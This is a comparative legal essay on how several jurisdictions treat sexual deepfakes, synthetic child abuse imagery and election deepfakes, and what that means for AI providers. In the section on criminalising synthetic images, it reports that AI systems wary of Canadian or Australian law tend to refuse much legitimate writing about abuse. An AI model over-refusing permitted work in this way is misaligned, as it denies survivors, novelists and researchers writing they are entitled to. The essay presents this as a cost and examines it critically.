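Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague in office clothes and asks for three versions, one showing her in underwear, one in a bikini, and one without the headscarf she always wears in public. Some laws would treat these images as intimate even though none of them would show her naked.

The US federal Act takes its definition from a 2022 law on civil claims. That definition covers sexual conduct and uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, so all three pictures fall outside it. Florida's test is whether the covering is "less than fully opaque", so sheer underwear can meet it but ordinary underwear does not.

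English law is wider. Section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act, which supplies the definition for the creation offence, includes genitals, buttocks or breasts covered only by underwear, and those visible through wet or transparent clothing. It does not mention swimwear. A bikini covers about as much as underwear does, but people ordinarily wear one in public, so it is arguable whether the second picture meets the definition.

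Canada's wording covers images of a person who is "nearly nude" but does not define the phrase. paNOW, a Canadian news site, reported that a committee of MPs adopted this wording over the objection of Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois, who said it was not specific enough. The committee rejected a further amendment from the New Democrat Leah Gazan, aimed at images of women and children that might stop short of full nudity. An image of a person in underwear probably meets the test, but a provider has no clear line to build into a filter.

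The EU directive's rule on fabricated material is narrower than any of these. It requires the person to appear "engaged in sexually explicit activities", so a fake nude of someone standing may fall outside it. The directive's other rule covers "intimate parts", so Fedorczyk's wider reading matters in practice.

Only Australia's Online Safety Act clearly covers the third picture. Its civil scheme, run by the eSafety Commissioner, treats an image as intimate if it shows someone without clothing of religious or cultural significance that she consistently wears in public, in circumstances where she could reasonably expect privacy. The scheme covers synthetic images, but according to an Australian parliamentary committee report, it applies to posting images or threatening to post them, not to creating them.

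These definitions require an image model to recognise different things. A classifier trained to detect nudity will miss the underwear picture that English law covers. Lowering its threshold enough to catch underwear will also block swimwear advertising and holiday photographs. No threshold will catch the headscarf case, because a picture of a bare-headed woman contains nothing unusual. The picture is intimate because she wears a headscarf in public, and the model can get that information only from the original photograph or the user.

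The English statute suggests a better test. A person who alters an existing photograph does not commit the creation offence if the alteration adds no intimate detail and no other person. A provider could similarly compare the upload with the output and refuse when the output exposes more of the body. If the system also tracked head coverings, it could handle the Australian case. The comparison would block some harmless requests, such as trying on swimwear virtually, unless the provider could reliably confirm that users were altering their own pictures. It would not work for users who type a name instead of uploading a photograph.

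### Laws that need no victim

Decency-based laws are older than consent-based ones. They also cover images of invented adults and, in some cases, written stories, which consent-based laws leave out.

The US Supreme Court set the American test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* in 1973. Material is obscene only if it meets all three parts of the test:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex.
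- The work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The test does not require the material to show a real person, so drawings and realistic images of invented adults can be obscene. In another 1973 case, the court held that a book without pictures can be too. But explicit content alone is not enough, and the test's third part protects most fiction with any serious purpose. Under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the government also cannot punish someone merely for keeping at home obscene material featuring adults.

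A provider can do little to automate this test, because a jury considers the whole work and the standards of its own community, while a classifier processes one image or one reply. US obscenity law gives a provider only a weak reason to refuse ordinary erotica about invented adults, so a company that declines all such requests is mostly making a business decision.

In Japan, Article 175 of the Penal Code punishes distributing or publicly displaying obscene material, including electronic data, with up to two years in prison. The courts ask whether the material needlessly arouses sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual shame and violates good sexual morals. Possession is an offence only if the person intends to sell the material. Commercial publishers usually obscure the genitals in response to the law.

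Japan's obscenity law also applies to fiction. The Supreme Court upheld convictions over a Japanese translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* in 1957 and the conviction of a publisher of an explicit comic in 2007. Written erotica now circulates widely in Japan, so the risk for text is mostly theoretical, but a realistic, uncensored image of an invented adult is much closer to what police pursue.

Article 175 also puts the provider at greater risk than the consent-based offences do, because it punishes the distributor. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a website distributes obscene data when it automatically sends a file to a customer who clicks to download it. An image service that sends an uncensored picture in response to a typed request looks similar, although the picture did not exist before the customer asked for it. For Japan, the provider could mask part of the image instead of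 refusing the whole request.

Indonesia's 2008 pornography law goes much further. It defines pornography to include drawings, cartoons, writing and even conversation that contain obscenity or sexual exploitation contrary to the community's moral norms. It bans producing and distributing explicit material, including images that merely give an impression of nudity. The definition covers invented adults and written stories, and could cover an erotic exchange with a chatbot. Masking would not be enough, so a provider that wanted to comply fully would have to refuse users there almost all sexual content.

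A sexual story about a real colleague may amount to harassment or defamation, but it is not NCII under any of the consent-based laws in the table. The English offence concerns images, and the new offences in New South Wales also cover audio but not writing. A chatbot that declines to write such a story is therefore applying a broader rule than those laws. That may still be sensible, since the colleague has not consented to the story either.

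### Objections to punishing creation and possession

The main objection to creation offences is that a picture seems harmless if nobody else sees it. People may lawfully imagine a colleague naked or write the fantasy down, so it is not obvious why making an image of it should be a crime.

Fedorczyk replies that making the image already violates the woman's autonomy and dignity. She adds that women who know anyone can make such images live with an "ever-present threat" and may withdraw from life online. Her evidence is stronger for sharing than for secret creation. She cites a survey in which 51 percent of revenge-porn victims had considered suicide, but others had distributed those victims' images. She also acknowledges that the studies of harm she relies on do not focus on deepfakes.

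A better reply is that a private file rarely stays safely private. It takes seconds to send, and the victim cannot recall it. *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images* (Dunn, 2024) describes how AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread widely on X in January 2024. If a law applies only once an image is published, most of the damage is done before the law can be used. The user loses little by comparison, at least where the law covers only realistic images of real people and not fantasy, prose or obvious cartoons.

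A more serious problem is that a law may cover too much, depending on how it is drafted. A satirist might make a realistic nude of a governor to mock his vanity. The federal Act's public-concern requirement would probably protect the satirist, and Canada has a defence for conduct that serves the public good. The EU directive preserves freedom of expression and of the arts. England allows a "reasonable excuse", but the accused has to prove it and the English Act does not define it. That Act does require the government to review within two years how the defence is working.

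Florida has no comparable protection. Its exemptions cover police, people reporting crimes, participants in legal proceedings and certain communications services. As written, the statute makes the satirist a felon even if she labels the picture as fake, so she would have to rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

It is uncertain how US courts would rule on that. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critique on a law professor's blog, argues that Congress passed the federal Act despite serious free-speech and due-process concerns. Senator Cory Booker briefly held up the bill over vague language and overbroad criminal penalties. Supporters can point to state supreme courts, including those of Illinois and Vermont, that upheld laws against sharing real intimate images. But those cases concerned disclosure. A defendant who had kept a synthetic image at home could argue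 that *Stanley* protects him. The state's best answer would be that this law protects an identifiable person, whereas *Stanley* was about offending public morals. Bans on the tools face a similar objection. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) calls Minnesota's ban ridiculously overbroad.

Possession offences are harder to defend. Even an offence that requires intent, as Korea's does, can apply to a journalist or researcher who knowingly keeps one of these images as evidence. Supporters answer that collecting these images creates demand for them, and that every stored copy can be shared again.

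Florida's law treats possession more carefully than creation, punishing only people who keep an image intending to promote it maliciously. This covers a collector who is about to post the file, but not a reporter who keeps it without that intent. The Dutch and Korean offences have no such limit, so an AI company that stores blocked outputs for safety review in the Netherlands or South Korea could need a legal justification.

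## Sexual depictions of children: who counts as a child and whether one must exist

Consent decides most cases about sexual images of adults, but it almost never matters for sexual images of children, because a 15-year-old's agreement doesn't make such an image lawful. The disputes are about which images show a "child". Every legal system has to set an age, and decide whether someone who only looks younger counts and whether the child must exist. Most countries agree on the age but disagree most about invented children, whom an image model can depict without a source photograph.

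### The age line

The United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, England and the EU all set the age limit for sexual images at 18, at least in their main national or federal law. South Korea's youth act is stricter and protects everyone under 19.

The age of consent is usually lower than the age limit for sexual images. It is 16 in England and Canada, and Japan raised it from 13 to 16 in 2023. The ages differ because an image can circulate among strangers for decades, and a 16-year-old who trusts a partner would find that hard to foresee. England also used 16 for photographs until the Sexual Offences Act 2003 raised the limit to 18.

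Some laws make exceptions for teenage couples. English law gives a defence to someone who photographs a consenting spouse or live-in partner aged 16 or 17. Directive 2011/93, which sets the EU's current minimum standard, lets member states exempt private images that young people above the age of consent agreed to make. These exceptions depend on a real relationship and real consent, and an image model can verify neither. They also do not apply to invented figures. A provider that used the local age of consent as its threshold would therefore get the law wrong in nearly every country.

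### Looking under 18

Under English law, whether a photograph shows a child depends on the subject's actual age. A court may infer that age from appearance, but an adult who merely looks 15 is not a child. The law treats a computer-made image that looks like a photograph as showing a child if the predominant impression it conveys is of a child, even if some of the physical features are adult.

Canada's definition covers a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18, and its Supreme Court has said the test is how a reasonable observer would see the figure. Australian federal law covers anyone who is, or appears to be, under 18. The EU directive also includes people who appear to be children, but states may exempt cases in which the person was an adult. The US Supreme Court rejected an "appears to be" test in 2002, partly because it could apply to mainstream films in which adult actors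 play teenagers.

A generated figure has no date of birth, so a court has to judge its age mostly by how old it looks. A user who types that the character is 18, or is an immortal several centuries old, does not make it look any older. But a prosecutor can use the user's words to show that an ambiguous figure was meant to depict a child.

A classifier strict enough to catch nearly every figure who could be 17 will also block many who look 20, but the penalties for letting through a figure who counts as a child are far heavier.

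### The United States: from Ferber to Anderegg

American law on this subject grew out of a free-speech question. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but much sexual material is not obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a state could ban sexual films of children without proving them obscene. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, later set out the reasoning in a judgment that Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces in full.

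The *Ferber* court relied on the harm to children. Making the film involves abuse, the film permanently records it, and each new viewing adds to the harm. Sales also give producers a reason to abuse more children, but the court thought the value of such films "exceedingly modest". In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it extended this reasoning to people who keep such images at home. *Stanley v. Georgia* had protected private possession of obscene films, but Ohio was trying to protect children by shrinking the market, whereas Georgia had been trying to protect the viewer's mind.

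None of this fits an image made without a child. Congress nevertheless extended the ban in 1996 to computer-generated pictures that appeared to show minors, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck that extension down. The government had offered four justifications, and the court rejected each one:

- Abusers could use the images to seduce children. The court replied that the state cannot ban material for adults because a child might be shown it.
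- The images might encourage paedophiles to offend. The government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse.
- Virtual images kept the market for real ones alive. The court found this implausible, since few producers would risk prison for abusing children if a computer image would sell as well.
- Prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from virtual ones. The court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

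The court left in place a separate ban on "morphed" images, which are altered versions of innocent pictures of real children. It noted that these images are closer to the ones in *Ferber* because they affect a real child's interests. Federal appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), have since upheld convictions for morphed images.

Congress tried again with the PROTECT Act of 2003. Its section 1466A covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, and expressly does not require the minor to exist. To stay within the Constitution, the main version of the offence requires the image to be obscene. The Act also rewrote the ordinary definition of child pornography to cover computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, but defendants can defeat most such charges by proving that no actual minor was involved.

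*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) concerns the use of section 1466A against AI-generated images. The government alleges that Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of young children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a child. They concede that the images show no actual child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. A unanimous panel upheld that dismissal on 25 August 2026, in an opinion by Lee.

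The panel first asked whether *Stanley* covers obscene material of this kind. The government said no, because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines and because *Stanley* concerned films of adults. The panel answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the ruling depended on the privacy of the home, whatever the films showed. It then asked whether the government had a strong enough reason to override that privacy, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. The government cited grooming, normalisation, the market and the difficulty of proof, but the panel held that *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected all four.

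The second step is questionable. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court rejected those arguments as grounds for banning speech that was not obscene and was therefore constitutionally protected. Anderegg's alleged images are obscene, so the remark about suppressing lawful speech applies less obviously to them. But *Stanley* protects home possession of material that is otherwise unprotected. The panel also noted that the government had merely restated its arguments from *Free Speech Coalition* about the link between virtual images and abuse, without adding support for them.

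Two of the three judges added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance, since computer images in 2002 were very different from today's. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, and the child-protection group PACT, in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The ordinary 90-day period for seeking Supreme Court review ended on 23 November 2026, unless the government obtained an extension or first asked for a rehearing. Until a higher court intervenes, the ruling binds federal courts in three states.

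*Anderegg* does not bind state courts, which can interpret the First Amendment themselves until the Supreme Court rules. *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Waukesha County charged a 20-year-old in January 2026 with three counts of possession under a new Wisconsin law on virtual images, and that his lawyer raised constitutional objections. The complaint alleges that he used an AI generator and photos. If those photos show real children, *Anderegg* would help him much less.

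The ruling gives AI companies almost no protection. It covers a person who keeps an image at home, but in later cases the Supreme Court found no matching right to receive obscene material from someone else or to move it across state lines. A hosted image service involves both whenever it sends a picture to a customer. A user who runs a downloaded model at home still faces the production charge, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison.

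### England, Canada and Australia

The first question in English law is whether an image looks like a photograph. Parliament added the term "pseudo-photograph" to the Protection of Children Act in 1994 to deal with early digital editing. It means an image, made by computer graphics or otherwise, that appears to be a photograph. Making or distributing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child carries up to ten years in prison, the same as for a real photograph, and possessing one carries up to five. Realistic AI output already fits this definition. English courts also treat deliberately downloading an indecent image as "making" it, so the user of a hosted model would have trouble arguing that only the company had made the picture.

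Drawings come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which made it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, real or imaginary, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence is narrower than the one for photographs. The image must be pornographic, it must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and it must show certain acts or focus on certain parts of the body. It therefore does not cover a mildly indecent drawing, though possessing an equally indecent pseudo-photograph is illegal. The more lenient rule does not apply to tracings of photographs, because the 1978 Act also covers images derived from photographs.

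Neither statute applies to stories. Publishing a story can be an offence under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, and possessing a manual on how to abuse children has been a crime since 2015, but neither of these offences covers privately owning a work of fiction.

Canada's definition is broader, covering visual representations of every kind, audio recordings and writing. Written material counts if it advocates or counsels unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18, or if its dominant characteristic is the description of such activity for a sexual purpose. The Supreme Court of Canada examined the possession offence in *R v Sharpe* (2001), a case about photographs and stories the defendant had written, and confirmed that the "person" depicted can be imaginary.

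The *Sharpe* court upheld the offence but read two exceptions into it. One covers writing or images that a person creates alone and keeps to themselves, solely for private use. The other covers recordings of lawful sexual activity that a person made or appears in and keeps private. The majority thought that punishing someone for a diary or a private sketch came close to punishing thought, and that such material posed little danger to children. At his retrial, Sharpe was convicted over the photographs but acquitted over the stories, which the judge found had some artistic merit. Parliament has since narrowed the artistic merit defence, which now requires a legitimate purpose, such as art, science or education, and no undue risk of harm to minors.

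The exception for private creations is hard to apply to generative AI. It is unclear whether a person who types a request into a hosted service has created the image "alone", and they do not keep it alone if the company stores a copy. Someone running a model on a home computer has a better argument, but a court might still doubt that a picture made by software trained on other people's images resembles a private sketch. In either case, the exception protects only the user, not a provider that supplies the image.

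Australian federal law goes about as far as Canada's and has no equivalent exception. "Child abuse material" includes material that depicts a person, or a representation of a person, who appears to be under 18, and material that describes such a person. The material must also be something that reasonable people would find offensive in all the circumstances. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), the Supreme Court of New South Wales upheld a conviction for sexual cartoons of child characters from *The Simpsons*. The judge held that "person" could include fictional or imaginary people, rejecting the defence's argument that a cartoon character with yellow skin and four fingers is not a person. Because the law also covers descriptions, a chatbot that writes a sexual story about a child can produce illegal material for an Australian user.

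### Japan and a Swedish limit

Japan, by contrast, excludes invented children. Its 1999 child pornography statute covers photographs, electronic records and other media that visibly depict a child, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the child must actually exist. Manga and anime are therefore outside the statute. When the Diet made possession a crime in 2014, lawmakers dropped a proposed clause calling for research into whether manga and anime contribute to abuse, after publishers and artists objected.

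The 2020 case ended in a conviction. The defendant had used computer graphics to make sexual images based on decades-old photographs of real girls. He argued that the girls had long since grown up. The court held that it was enough for the image to depict a real person as a child, whatever her age when he made it. The Japanese rule therefore covers computer images, but only if they involve a real child.

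It is less clear how the statute applies when a model joins a real child's face to a generated body, because the statute is concerned with the body, which belongs to no real person. In 2025, Tottori prefecture amended its youth-protection ordinance to ban sexual images made by processing a real child's picture with AI. Like the statute, the ordinance does not cover wholly invented children. Sexual images of them fall only under Japan's general obscenity law, which punishes distribution but not private possession.

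Sweden's criminal code bans pornographic pictures of children and does not exclude drawings, but the country's Supreme Court limited the ban in 2012. Lower courts had convicted a translator of Japanese comics for keeping manga images on his computer, and the Supreme Court acquitted him. It agreed that 39 of the drawings were pornographic pictures of children. But 38 of them showed imaginary figures that nobody could mistake for real children, and the court found that punishing him for those would restrict freedom of expression more than necessary. The remaining drawing was realistic enough to fall within the offence, but the court excused his possession of it because of his work with comics.

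The case is of limited use to a provider because the professional translator had a reason to own the picture, and most users who ask a model for one would not. The broader part of the ruling draws the constitutional line at realism, which English law also uses to separate one offence from another.

### The EU: the 2011 directive and its replacement

Directive 2011/93 requires member states to criminalise four kinds of material (Article 2(c)): visual depictions of a real child in sexually explicit conduct, depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes, the same material showing a person who appears to be a child, and "realistic images" of a child. The last category covers convincing AI images of children who don't exist. The directive doesn't require states to ban cartoons or written stories, but they may do so. Germany, for example, punishes distributing drawings and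 writings that sexually depict children under 14, but punishes possession only if the content shows a real or realistic event.

The directive also lets states choose not to punish people for realistic images they make and keep entirely for private use, if there is no risk of dissemination and nobody used sexual material involving actual or apparent children to produce them. The drafters in 2011 were probably thinking of someone working with graphics software. With a generative model, the last condition raises the question of whether training counts as use. If a model learned from a dataset containing abuse images, a prosecutor could argue that every realistic sexual image of a child it produces fails the condition. A defendant could answer that "used for the purpose of its production" means material the maker worked from directly.

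A replacement is close to adoption. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) in February 2024. The member states settled their position that December, in the Council of the EU's *The draft Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Parliament adopted its position by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2025). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026. It includes updated definitions, higher maximum penalties and more time to prosecute, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

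The deal is not yet law. Parliament's civil liberties committee approved it on 4 November 2026, but both institutions still had to adopt it formally, according to *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children*, a legislative tracker from BILL. Member states must then write it into national law. Until they do, the 2011 rules and the national options under them still apply.

The changes include a new offence of designing, adapting or distributing AI systems to produce this material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines*. Another change extends the law to text for the first time. Producing, possessing or distributing a manual on abusing children would carry up to two years in prison, according to ALDE Party's *Justice for victims as EU takes steps to end child sexual abuse* (2026). In talks on a separate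 regulation, the Council of the EU and Parliament provisionally agreed to include such handbooks in the definition of CSAM. The change concerns instructions, so it would not by itself make fiction illegal. But a chatbot that gave the same advice in conversation could generate a prohibited text, and a provider should not assume that the EU's definition covers only pictures.

### The law by medium

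In the table, the photograph shows a real child and the other material shows or describes an invented one. The entries for England and Wales, Canada, Australia and Japan give the law at the end of 2025. The US entry reflects *Anderegg*, and the EU entry gives the minimum under the 2011 directive.

| Jurisdiction | Photograph | Photorealistic synthetic image | Drawing | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
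| United States (federal) | Illegal, including at home | Illegal to make or share if obscene; home possession protected in the Seventh Circuit | Same as for synthetic images | Not CSAM; sharing can be obscenity |
| England and Wales | Illegal | Illegal on the same terms as a photograph | Possession illegal if pornographic and obscene in the statutory sense | Fiction illegal only if published and obscene; abuse manuals illegal to possess |
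| Canada | Illegal, except some private recordings of lawful acts | Illegal, except material a person makes and keeps alone | Same as for synthetic images | Illegal if it advocates abuse or mainly describes it for a sexual purpose; same exception |
| Australia (federal) | Illegal | Illegal if offensive to reasonable people | Same as for synthetic images | Same as for synthetic images |
| Japan | Illegal | Not CSAM; sharing can be obscenity | Not CSAM; sharing can be obscenity | Not CSAM; sharing can be obscenity |
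| EU minimum | Illegal | Illegal; states may exempt some private images | No duty to ban unless realistic | No duty to ban; manuals to be added |

Under these laws, providers of text-only chatbots face the highest risk in Canada and Australia. Providers of image models face serious penalties in almost every jurisdiction in the table if their models produce sexual images of children that look like photographs.

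### Should wholly synthetic images be a crime?

Few people dispute that the law should criminalize sexual images of real children. Supporters of a ban on such images of wholly invented children rely mostly on three claims, and the strength of the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Some argue that no such image is victimless, because the model learned from real people. PACT, for example, says that AI-generated CSAM "is not created in a vacuum". The concurrence in *Anderegg* cites research that found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. The two judges suggested that demand for training material could give people a new reason to seek out real abuse images, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*.

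The finding about the dataset is solid, but it supports less than the judges suggest. Companies that automatically collect billions of pictures pick up illegal ones by accident, and this creates no demand for more. The market argument is much stronger against someone who deliberately gathers abuse images to adapt a model. Using images of children's abuse to build a product also wrongs those children, whatever its effect on the market. But this wrong depends on how the model was built, so it gives no reason to punish an image from a model whose developer had removed such material. A legislature that relied on this wrong alone would regulate only training data.

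Investigators make a more practical argument. When police find a realistic image, they have to work out whether it shows a real child who needs rescuing, and every synthetic image takes time away from that work. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports from US technology companies, has said that images showing no real child strain police resources and hinder the identification of real victims. Offenders may also alter genuine abuse images to make them look generated.

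This is probably the best reason for a ban, and it has become stronger since 2002. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in *Free Speech Coalition* partly because the government could not name a defendant who had won an acquittal by claiming that the images were computer-made. He added that the answer might change if technology made such a defence succeed. Today's realistic images make the defence far more plausible, though the government's brief in *Anderegg* largely repeated the old prediction that it would succeed. The argument supports bans on photorealistic images but not on drawings or prose, because investigators won't mistake a cartoon or fictional character for a real child they need to find.

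The third claim is that the material normalises abuse and leads some viewers to commit it. If true, this would justify the broadest bans, since a drawing or a story might have the same effect, but it has the weakest evidence. The Seventh Circuit surveyed the research and called it inconclusive. Its survey included a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, which found that 43.9 percent of federal possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. Those offenders had been convicted, so they may not resemble other viewers, and the timing of their conduct doesn't show that viewing caused it. The commission had earlier reported that most research at the time did not find that viewing such material causes people without other risk factors to offend.

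A related worry, that these images could be used for grooming, has firmer support. Courts have recorded many cases in which abusers showed sexual images to children to lower their resistance, and a generated image could be used the same way. But the law can punish showing the image to a child, as in the transfer charge against Anderegg, without punishing everyone who owns one.

Opponents of a ban say that the criminal law should not punish someone for an image that involved no child and reached no one else. *Stanley* and *Sharpe* both rest on that concern. It applies strongly to a private drawing or diary, where the state would be punishing something close to imagination, but less so to a photorealistic file, which police cannot distinguish from a record of abuse once it circulates.

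Some opponents also hope that synthetic images will replace real ones and so spare children. The Supreme Court assumed something similar in its 2002 remark about the market, but it was reasoning about incentives and cited no data. That reasoning holds only if buyers regard real and invented images as interchangeable. Some buyers may want images of a real child because the abuse happened, and much of this material is traded without payment, so cheaper production would not necessarily drive abusers out of the market. Nobody has shown that generated images either reduce or increase abuse.

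A more concrete problem is that laws on drawings and text can reach comics, novels about abuse and survivors' own accounts. People who write or keep these depend on a prosecutor's view of what is offensive or has artistic value. In Canada, it took a trial to establish that Sharpe's stories had enough merit. An AI system cannot hold such a trial, so a provider that fears Canadian or Australian law will tend to refuse a good deal of legitimate writing about abuse.

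The evidence supports punishing people who make or distribute photorealistic images, whether or not the child exists. Punishing private possession of these images is more debatable, but the problem investigators face is a reasonable basis for it. The case for punishing drawings and fiction that involve no real child depends almost entirely on a causal claim that researchers have not established.

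### Where the systems agree

Every jurisdiction in the table bans sexual photographs of real people under 18 and punishes possession as well as distribution. Most also ban sexual images made by altering a real child's picture. South Korea punishes face swaps under one of two statutes. Japan's position on them is the main uncertainty.

Agreement is nearly as wide on photorealistic images of invented children, at least on making and sharing them. England treats them as photographs, Canada and Australia include them in broad definitions, EU states must ban them but may exempt private use, and US law covers those that are obscene. Japan is the clear exception, though distributing an explicit image there can still break obscenity law. The American and Canadian exceptions protect people who keep material privately, so a company that generates images for customers cannot rely on them.

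The legal systems begin to differ when the child depicted does not look real. The same sexual drawing of an imaginary child can be a crime to own in England, constitutionally protected in Sweden and outside the child pornography statute in Japan. Canada and Australia can also treat a written story as CSAM, which the other systems generally do not.

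## Deepfakes in elections and rights over one's likeness

Laws differ even more on non-sexual deepfakes than on sexual ones. A realistic video of a politician saying something she never said may be a lie, a joke or a campaign advertisement. South Korea bans nearly all deepfake campaign material before an election. A US federal court has struck down a narrower ban in California, and the Danish government proposes to let the person imitated decide whether to allow the deepfake.

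### Korea's 90-day ban

Article 82-8 of Korea's Public Official Election Act bans election campaigning with AI images, audio and video that are hard to tell from reality in the 90 days before a vote. It covers producing and editing the material as well as posting it, so a user can commit the offence before anyone else sees the result. When parliament passed the law in December 2023, The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* reported a maximum penalty of seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. Making a sexual deepfake carries the same maximum. Outside the 90 days, campaigners may use realistic AI material if they label it.

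The ban followed the 2022 presidential race, in which the People Power Party used a popular AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, to answer voters' questions. After he won, some of the party's local candidates used an avatar of him to fake his endorsement, and the election commission had no penalty to apply. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that lawmakers first leaned towards allowing labelled deepfakes at any time. Committee member Jang Dong-hyeok objected that fake videos were hard to define and easy to abuse, and the committee moved to a blanket ban.

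As a result, the ban applies whether or not a fake harms anyone. In May 2026, an AI image circulated of a man in a party jacket, seen from behind, carrying his shopping through a market. He looked like Cho Kuk, a by-election candidate, whose campaign denied making the image. The picture is harmless, but the ban would cover making it to help him win.

Article 82-8 has no exception for satire, and the National Election Commission reads it strictly. At a meeting with internet companies and chatbot developers before the 2025 presidential election, the commission said that any possibility of voters misunderstanding a deepfake was enough for a violation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

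In practice, the commission mostly gets posts deleted. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the commission found 129 violations in the first three weeks of the ban. Korea JoongAng Daily reported 10,510 for the 2025 presidential election. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the commission had requested 8,832 deletions by 20 May. By then, the authorities had also issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and requested one investigation.

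Criminal cases have been rare. Police had indicted nobody under the ban when Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election* covered the 2025 race. During that campaign, the commission filed a complaint over images of candidates in prison uniforms and news-style videos with AI announcers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. In December 2025, the commission reported fining two people 5 million won (about $3,400) each, which MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) described as the first enforcement case. These were presumably administrative penalties, since only a court can impose a criminal fine.

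Korea JoongAng Daily instead identifies a February 2026 case as the first complaint to police. Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district in Ulsan, had posted a fake news report that *TIME* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. The 90-day period had not yet begun, and the complaint accused him of spreading false information with a deepfake.

According to these figures, the authorities enforce the ban mainly by having posts removed and seldom use the criminal penalty. The figures don't measure whether the ban protected voters. The commission also has trouble finding material in private group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

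### The network law of July 2026

A broader Korean law, which amends the country's main statute on online information, took effect in July 2026 and applies all year. Courts can order news organisations and influencers to pay up to five times the proven loss if they spread false or manipulated information for profit or to cause harm. Repeat offenders face fines of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000), and platforms with more than a million daily users must have a system for handling reports, according to JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information*.

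The Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization, an industry body, says the network law covers only people who know the content is false or manipulated and intend to cause harm or gain an unfair benefit. The content must also infringe someone's rights or the public interest. It says the law excludes satire and parody, but that exclusion does not apply to the election ban in Article 82-8, so a satirical deepfake could be lawful under the network law and still be a crime under the election ban.

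Critics object that private platforms will decide what counts as manipulated, and that their differing standards could discourage political speech. The law, like the removal rules for intimate images, gives a company that only generates videos little direct reason to refuse requests.

### Why California's ban failed

California's AB 2839, signed in September 2024, banned "materially deceptive" election content, meaning audio or visual media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. The ban covered fakes of a candidate that were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning, starting 120 days before an election. Anyone who received such content could sue. Satire was lawful only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format.

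Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He and the satirical site The Babylon Bee both sued over AB 2839. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) that the law violated the First Amendment.

Judge John Mendez found that the law discriminated by topic and by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than everyone else. A law like that must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

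California tried to avoid this test by comparing the banned content to defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. The judge rejected both comparisons. AB 2839 covered content that was merely likely to do harm, and it extended beyond reputation to "electoral prospects", which defamation law does not protect. Unlike fraud law, it did not require that a victim had relied on the lie or been injured by it.

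The judge accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest but found that the state had gone straight to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and counter-speech. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account of the ruling by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, the required disclaimer would "kill the joke". The court also held the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it.

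Korea's ban avoids one of these defects, since it treats flattering and damaging fakes alike. But it restricts speech based on its topic, and it makes no exception for satire, even when the satire is labeled. An American court would very probably strike it down.

California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes briefs filed in January and March 2026, which concern a companion law, AB 2655, that required large platforms to take down deceptive election content. The challengers argue that this law also conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

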